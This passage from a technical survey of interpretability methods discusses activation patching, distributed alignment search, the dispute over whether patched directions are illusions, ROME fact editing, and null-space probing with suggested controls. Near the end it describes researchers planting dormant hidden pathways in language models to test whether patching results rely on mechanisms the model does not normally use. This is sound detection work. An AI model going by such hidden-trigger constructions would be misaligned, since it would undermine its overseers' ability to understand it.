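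A map of effective attention doesn't show the role of attention sinks, because a token that contributes nothing has an effective weight of zero, no matter how much attention it takes from other tokens.

Effective attention also hides a difference that ordinary attention shows. It is the same for all three sets of weights in the table, because it depends only on the output and the tokens' contributions. Suppose a change to the text raised the second token's contribution from 1 to 2 without altering the attention weights. The output would rise to 2, rise to 1.6 or stay at 1, depending on which weights the head had computed, and only the ordinary weights predict which. Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would produce the output for one text, just as the row-space part of an image is the smallest image that would produce a layer's output. It can show that a peak in an attention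 map was unnecessary for the output, but it does not reliably show what would happen if the text changed.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the original analysis omits how a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys. The dimension of the key vectors restricts which weights the head can produce, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives that the algebra allows.

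### Copying one direction of an activation

Activation patching tests an explanation by intervening in the model. A researcher runs the model on a source input, stores the activation of one component, and then runs the model on a base input with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now gives the answer for the source input, the component seems to carry the relevant information.

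Subspace patching copies only part of the activation. If h is the component's activation on the base input, h′ is its activation on the source input and v is a unit vector, the patch replaces h with

```
h + (v·h′ − v·h) v
```

Researchers often find v by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch makes the model behave as if a chosen feature of the input had changed.

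Makelov and colleagues describe how a patch that replaces an activation's component along a direction v with that of another activation can succeed even if the model does not use v to represent the feature. The patch has an effect only if the two activations differ along v and movement along v changes the output. Two unrelated directions can each meet one of these conditions. A causally disconnected direction varies with the feature but does not affect the output. A dormant direction hardly varies on the inputs studied, but the output would change if something activated it. Patching along either direction alone does nothing. When v is the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation along v. Part of that movement is along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

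Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network simply returns x. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| What the patch copies | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), which is disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
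| (0, 1, 0), which is dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, their sum | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1), which normally carries x | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two values, and the output becomes 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as if x′ had replaced x.

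The third hidden value, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The second is now 2, but it is 0 for every input the network can receive. The patch therefore changed the answer by putting the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". The model usually continues with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream encoding the repeated name's position in the first sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it.

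The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier research found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this block's hidden values that seemed to carry the position signal. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names.

The effect of each patch is the percentage by which it reduced the difference between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one. Without a patch, this difference averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one. A drop of 100 per cent would remove the model's preference for the correct name, and a negative drop means that the patch strengthened it.

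| What the patch copied | Drop in logit difference | Cases where the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

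In the MLP, copying one direction nearly halved the logit difference, but copying all the hidden values, which include that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the null part of the direction cut its effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent, although patching the null part alone had no effect. A disconnected direction and a dormant one would together produce this pattern. The activations confirm it, because the two orders of the names differed much more along the null part than along the row-space part.

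About 42 per cent of the direction's squared length lies in the down-projection's null space, compared with about 75 per cent for a random direction. The evidence against the direction is that removing this null part eliminates most of the direction's effect.

By contrast, removing the null part of the residual-stream direction barely weakens its effect. No direction in the stream is null for every later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined "null" relative to three of the heads that read the signal. They recommend applying methods such as DAS to the residual stream because every update to a token passes through it.

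Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The pattern also appeared when Makelov and colleagues patched 100 dimensions at once. They found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The patch worked with random weights because it requires very little of the MLP. The down-projection can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, so some combination of hidden values will write the position signal. The hidden values are computed from a stream that already contains this signal, so some of their variation in the down-projection's large null space will also reflect it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the stream.

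### Why fact editing can work in the wrong layer

The same combination can change a model's answers to factual questions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the hidden values of an MLP in GPT-2 XL. Patching along this direction from a prompt about the Colosseum to one about the Eiffel Tower made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the null part of the direction, and patching all the hidden values made almost no difference.

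This helps explain a puzzle about ROME, a method for editing facts. ROME replaces an MLP's down-projection W with W + abᵀ, for vectors a and b. For hidden values x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the block's output. A patch along v adds (v·x′ − v·x)Wv. Both interventions add a fixed vector to the output, scaled by a single number computed from the hidden values.

A patch can imitate a given edit only if Wv points along a. This fixes the row-space part of v up to a multiple but leaves its null part free, so one can choose the null part to make v·x follow b·x closely. Makelov and colleagues did this with a slightly more general patch, in which v need not have unit length. In layers 20 to 35, the patches closely matched ROME's edits.

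They scored each intervention by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Without the null part, every patch scored below 0.001. They also showed the reverse, that each one-dimensional patch has a corresponding edit with nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

Other researchers had found that ROME can change a fact even when it edits a layer that does not seem to store it. A dormant direction would make this possible. Makelov and colleagues do not object to using one to edit a model, since an edit is meant to change what the model does. But a successful edit would not show that the layer had stored the original fact.

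### Whether these directions are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their group developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find features spread over many neurons, and they regard the directions it finds as part of how the network works.

The three-value network shows why this position is reasonable. The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, and patching them separately from a source of 5 into a base of 1 changes the output by +4, −4 and +4. One can therefore describe the network as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that cancel and one that remains. The first direction is the supposed illusion. Nothing in the function the network computes favours the description in which only the third hidden value matters. Makelov and colleagues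 concede that rotating the hidden layer would give (1, 1, 0)/√2 the role that (0, 0, 1) has now. If features are spread over many neurons, researchers have no reason to prefer directions aligned with single neurons.

Wu and colleagues add that the directions in which activations vary across real inputs need not be orthogonal to the next layer's null space. An accurate description of how a feature changes the activations will therefore usually have a null component. They conclude that a test that penalises null components can reject good explanations.

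They illustrate this with (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector keeps only 20 per cent of the original effect. But this result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the row-space part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to unit length:

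| Direction | Output after the full patch | With the row-space part as it is | With the row-space part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Rescaling removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss worse. They are still right that the test fails here. Without rescaling, the faithful direction does worse than the supposed illusion. With rescaling, the two are indistinguishable, because the output depends on only one direction and every patch direction with a nonzero row-space component then has the same row-space component.

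GPT-2's down-projection reads 768 directions, so the test is more informative there. The geometric argument does not explain why the MLP direction lost most of its effect. If v points along the change in the activations, patching along v copies the whole change. Patching along its rescaled row-space part copies only the part of the change that the next layer reads, so the output is the same. A null part is therefore harmless by itself. The MLP direction's loss of effect suggests that it does not match how name order normally changes the part of the activation that affects the output.

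Wu and colleagues also question the measurements. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They point out that halving the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual change was much larger. A 46.7 per cent drop from the average logit difference would reduce the odds on the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The model's answer usually stays the same, but Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together could reverse it.

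The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each DAS direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may have learned only to return the source's answer. A good explanation should also work on facts not used in training.

Their own experiments with the indirect-object task show that DAS can find real distributed signals. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the model's answer in about 70 per cent of cases. A direction in that layer's attention output switched it in 48 per cent, but a direction confined to any one attention head never did, so the signal seems to depend on several heads together. In the layer 8 MLP, however, Wu and colleagues also got only about 4 per cent, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order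 of the names.

Both groups agree that this MLP does little in the task, but they disagree about how to describe a direction in it that can still change the answer. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel, as in x − x + x, but consider it unlikely. Directions like this one should exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. They also assume that components such as MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units, since a rotation that mixed them could make the misleading direction look natural. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is real, but the patch works equally well on random weights, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these directions reveal something the MLP has learned.

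### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study why patching only the directions learned by DAS often changes the output more than patching the entire activation at the same place, even though the activation contains those directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate features, the typical score for DAS is two to three times the score for whole-state patching.

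Their explanation generalises the sum x − x + x. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If the output responds linearly, the effects are:

```
whole activation:          w·Δ
one direction d:           (w·d)(d·Δ)
largest for any direction: ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)
```

The effects of patching along each of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the full patch. Patching along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the other directions together push the output back. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between w and Δ. In the three-value network, patching along that direction would change the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source input gives only 5.

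If w and Δ are at right angles, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying only its component along the direction halfway between them still has one. Here Δ is disconnected, w is dormant, and the halfway direction is their sum. This is the case Makelov and colleagues describe, and it is one end of a range. Milder versions can occur wherever w and Δ point in different directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the training objective determines where in this range a learned direction ends up. DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch matches what the source input would produce. They tested this on fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting at the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input.

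When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, patching along its direction had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of patching the whole state, depending on the model. When only the objective was changed, to a squared error with the whole-state effect as its target, the median distance from that effect was 3 per cent. For tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle between w and the average Δ was about 80 degrees. At that angle, the largest possible effect is about 3.3 times that of the whole state, so DAS can exceed the whole-state effect by a wide margin.

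In six smaller models, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in the residual stream, each a part of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at about 90 per cent of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state, either there alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, but they show that working in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, does not prevent the problem.

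Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed 58 per cent of the total excess. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state would not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and with one other part of the sentence, and use the version with the larger effect as the reference.
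2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective selected.
3. If the learned direction has an effect and whole-state patching does not, do not treat the result as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed. The whole procedure requires no gradients and at most five patched runs of the model for each pair of inputs.

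In the indirect-object experiment, the third step would rule out the MLP direction, because its effect was 46.7 per cent while the whole MLP's was −8 per cent. The second step would give a weaker reason to doubt the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, because its effect of 140.7 per cent also exceeds the whole state's 123.6 per cent.

The check would be less useful if the network really contained two signals that cancel, because whole-state patching measures only their combined effect and would show no effect where both were active. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether an excess is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would put it, "evidence of latent causal structure".

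The check also measures only the size of an effect. In the three-value network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output as much as the whole activation, so its ratio is one and it passes. (0, 0, 1) also passes, and null removal with rescaling cannot distinguish the two either.

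## When a null direction can be said to mean something

Suppose that a probe can tell from the null components of ResNet50's features whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier ignores this property. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe can read the property from the null component.
2. The network therefore represents the property there.
3. The head's output does not depend on the null component.
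4. The network therefore ignores the property.

The first step is a measurement and the third follows from the algebra. The other two are inferences, and both can fail.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe's accuracy reflects what the probe has learned as well as what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, try to separate the two. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

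| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

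Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks do not resemble language, because they give a word the same tag in every sentence, while a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make any set of tags easier for the probe to memorise.

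The method needs adapting for image classifiers. Photographs, unlike words, usually don't recur, so no probe could predict a random label for a new photograph. One could instead randomly assign each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to one of two groups. If a probe on the null component can predict the group for new photographs, it can identify classes. A probe for outdoor scenes might then succeed only because it has learned that jeeps are usually outdoors and toasters are not. Testing it on indoor and outdoor photographs of the same class would remove that shortcut.

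A property can also appear in the null component without any training. Even a network with random weights computes features that vary with an image's colours and brightness, and the null space of a head with random weights would probably contain much of this information. On average, a randomly oriented subspace with 1,048 of 2,048 dimensions preserves about half of the squared distance between two features, so groups of photographs that are far apart in the whole feature space usually stay apart in the subspace. A successful probe on ResNet50's null components may therefore show only that the features contain the property.

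According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity means that the activations genuinely encode the property. The network may still not use the property, and amnesic probing is meant to test whether it does.

### When the property is also in the row space

The features may encode a property twice, as in the two-coordinate example used for SING's translator. A probe can then read the property perfectly from the null component, even though the logits depend only on the other copy. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible classifier had a second copy of the digit labels among the numbers it didn't use for classification.

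A property can appear in both the row-space and null components even if the features record it only once. In the three-feature head from the first section, suppose that only the first feature records the property. Its direction, (1, 0, 0), is the sum of a row-space part, (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), and a null part, (1/3, 1/3, −1/3). Raising the property by 1 therefore raises the first logit by 1 and also changes the null component. Nearly every direction in feature space has a part in both spaces, so a property that the head uses will normally affect the null component too.

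The trace may contain nothing new. Suppose that x has a variance of 1, and that two features record it with independent errors, of variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best linear head for predicting x gives the features weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Linear probes could then explain these shares of the variance in x:

| Probe's input | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Null component | 12% |
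| Row-space part | 56% |
| Whole feature | 56% |

The null component predicts x to some extent but adds no information about x beyond what is in the row-space part, which the head already uses. As with SING's translator, the relevant comparison is between the row-space part and the whole feature.

The comparison also depends on the type of probe. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear classifier in place of the usual unembedding matrix. In runs where the model had not arranged the numbers in a circle, the classifier reached about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for a linear probe on the same activations. If a linear probe fails on the row-space part, the property may still be there in a form that later nonlinear layers can use.

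### When something else reads the direction

A direction that has no effect on one readout may affect another. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) used this idea to explain how a brain can prepare a movement without making it. Monkeys saw a target but had to hold still until a signal to reach for it. During the wait, activity in the motor cortex changed while the muscles hardly responded.

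The researchers fitted a matrix that predicted muscle activity from neural activity during the reach, then applied it to neural activity during the wait. Most of that activity lay in the matrix's null space. In the simplest case, a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity. If one neuron's activity rises by 3 and the other's falls by 3, the muscle's input stays the same, but the input to a circuit that responds to their difference changes by 6.

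*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports evidence that this preparatory activity helps set up the movement, even though it has no apparent effect on the muscles. For each reach direction, the preparatory pattern was similar in every situation, including reaches that the monkeys started themselves and fast, almost automatic reaches. In the fast reaches, it came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement activity.

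The null-space explanation is disputed. In a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) argues that the fitted weights may not correspond to real connections, because a shared input could make neurons and muscles vary together. The monkeys also had to keep their eyes on a central point during the wait, so the null activity could reflect gaze or attention. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020), preparatory activity in an area that controls eye movements predicted the movement that followed, which is evidence against the null-space explanation there.

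The objection about connections does not apply to a null space computed from a network's own weights, because those weights are the connections. The objection about gaze still applies in a similar form, because a null component that seems to encode one property may instead encode another correlated with it.

In an ordinary image classifier, only the head uses the final features, so other uses matter mainly when separate software takes those features as input. Other uses matter much more in language models, where entropy neurons affect the output through directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

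In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore define a "behavioral null-space" that can cover all the later computation. A change v belongs to it if adding v to each activation in a chosen set leaves the output the same. Unlike the null space that Li and Short define for a whole network, the behavioral null-space need not be a subspace. Suppose the output depends only on whether a number is positive, and the chosen activations are 4 and 5. Adding −3 leaves the output unchanged, but adding −6, which is twice that change, does not.

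Even an exact null component can affect an explanation that divides a logit among individual features, although it does not affect the logit itself. In the three-feature head, null removal turns the feature vector (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 1). The first logit, which is the sum of the first and third features, is 2 in both cases, but the first feature contributes all of it before null removal and only half afterwards. Grant and colleagues make the same point about matrix multiplication in general, and conclude that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

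### Why weights alone cannot name a null direction

Suppose a head uses only the first of three features, and the second encodes colour and the third texture. An SVD routine could return (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as the null directions, which match colour and texture. It could equally return (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, which mix the two. Both pairs span the same null space, so the head's weights give no basis for choosing between them.

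The same is true of any null space with more than one dimension. If the columns of Vₙ are null directions and Q is any rotation, then

```
W(VₙQ) = (WVₙ)Q = 0
(VₙQ)(VₙQ)ᵀ = VₙVₙᵀ
```

The first line shows that the rotated directions are also null. The second shows that the projector does not change, so each feature still has the same null component. A researcher can therefore measure or describe the null component of a particular photograph, but the seventh null direction in a list has no special status. All null directions have a singular value of zero, so singular values cannot rank them either.

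Directions in an effective null space usually have different singular values, which give them an order. But if the values are close together, the directions are unstable, so a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, the matrix with 0.010 and 0.011 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its input directions. Changing each zero to 0.0005 rotates them by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 1 and 2, the same change would rotate them by about 0.03 degrees.

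Data can supply some of the structure that the weights lack. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) rotates a model's activation space and divides it into blocks, choosing the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. A block's activations should fall into a limited set of patterns if it records only one kind of information, such as the previous word, but spread out if it mixes two kinds, because these can combine in many ways. When two blocks still share too much information, the method merges them.

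Huang and Hahn tested the blocks in GPT-2 Small on five pieces of information that earlier research had located in the model. They patched one block at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly across blocks) to nearly 1 (almost all in one block). The learned blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation with the same block sizes and 0.38 for the better of two arrangements of principal components. Different blocks in the same layer seemed to encode the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Some small blocks had no clear interpretation.

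This method only partly removes the ambiguity. Rotating a block does not change the distances within it, so the method can identify a block but not the individual directions inside it. The method also does not use the weights that read the activations, so a block may lie partly in their null space and partly in their row space.

If a researcher applied the method only to null components, every block would lie inside the null space. Patching a block would then leave the reader's output unchanged, so it could not confirm what the block does for that reader. The researcher would have to name each block by comparing inputs with similar values in it, and the names would describe how the activations vary, not how the reader uses them.

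### Null directions left over from training

A direction may be null only because the layer's training inputs had no component along it. Suppose an image classifier codes black pixels as 0 and the corners of every training image are black. A corner pixel's weights are then always multiplied by zero during training, so changing them can't reduce the training loss.

With plain gradient descent and weight decay, one training step changes the weight matrix as follows:

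```
W  →  (1 − ηλ)W − ηgxᵀ
```

If a direction v is at right angles to every training input x of a layer with weight matrix W, then xᵀv = 0. Each input contributes a term gxᵀ to the gradient of the loss with respect to W, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. These terms don't change Wv, so each training step only multiplies Wv by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 100,000 steps shrink Wv to about 0.7 per cent of its starting size.

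By then the direction is in the effective null space, although the network has not learned that the corners are irrelevant. Without weight decay, the response would have kept its random starting value, and the direction would be dormant instead of null. Adam, a common optimiser, scales each weight's update separately, so its updates need not be multiples of x and may also change the response along v.

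This explanation does not apply if the training inputs vary substantially along the null direction. If training with weight decay has converged, the gradient of the loss exactly balances the decay, which gives

```
Wv = −(1/λ) × average of g(v·x)
```

For a classifier head trained with cross-entropy, g contains the errors in the predicted probabilities. A direction is null when, for every class, the product of the error and the features' component along that direction averages to zero, so giving the direction a small weight would not reduce the training loss. The property may be irrelevant to the task, or the head may already get the same information from other directions.

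The formula also makes it unlikely that a trained head will use one exact copy of a property and give the other zero weight, as in the two-coordinate example. Both copies have the same average product with the errors, so a converged head gives them equal weights. Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier could ignore a copy because its design, not training, determined which numbers served as logits.

### Controls that would support a reading

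The following checks would support the claim that a network encodes a property but has learned to ignore it:

| Check | Alternative explanation | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe random subspaces with as many dimensions as the null space | Any subspace of that size contains the property | The null component predicts it better than nearly all of them |
| Probe the same network with untrained weights | The input and architecture supply the property | The trained network does clearly better |
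| Probe the row-space part and the whole feature | The reader already has the information | The whole feature does clearly better |
| Measure how all other readers respond to the direction | Another component uses it | None of them responds noticeably, including normalisation steps |
| Change the property in the input | The output depends on the property by another route | The output stays nearly the same |

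The random subspaces should give a range of results as well as an average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions as controls, and scales its results by the spread of each because the two differ more in spread than in average.

Removing the null component can't show whether a classifier uses a property, because the classifier's output stays the same whatever that component contains. Changing the input is a better test. To test whether the classifier uses the outdoor setting of a photograph, for example, one could replace outdoor backgrounds with indoor ones, keep the objects, and compare the logits. If the logits changed much more than they did after edits of similar size that kept the scene outdoors, the classifier's output would depend on the setting, whatever a probe found in the null component.

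Changing an activation directly can help test other components that read it, but it may produce an activation that no input would. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, moved the activations of language models away from their natural distribution. The resulting change in output may come from a mechanism the model does not normally use.

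In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect this. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had relied on them.

An activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide. On a gendered-pronoun task, two distance measures identified the successes that relied on hidden pathways with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. In a small synthetic network, site-distance measures set to catch 90 per cent of harmful changes also flagged at least 93 per cent of harmless changes in the null space.

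Liu and Chen's own test restricts neurons downstream of the intervention to the range of values they take on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. It flagged none of the harmless null-space changes in the synthetic network. In the language models, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

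The test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it flagged about 30 per cent of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. They regard the flagged interventions as candidates for a wrong mechanism, since an unmodified model has no known hidden pathway to switch off.
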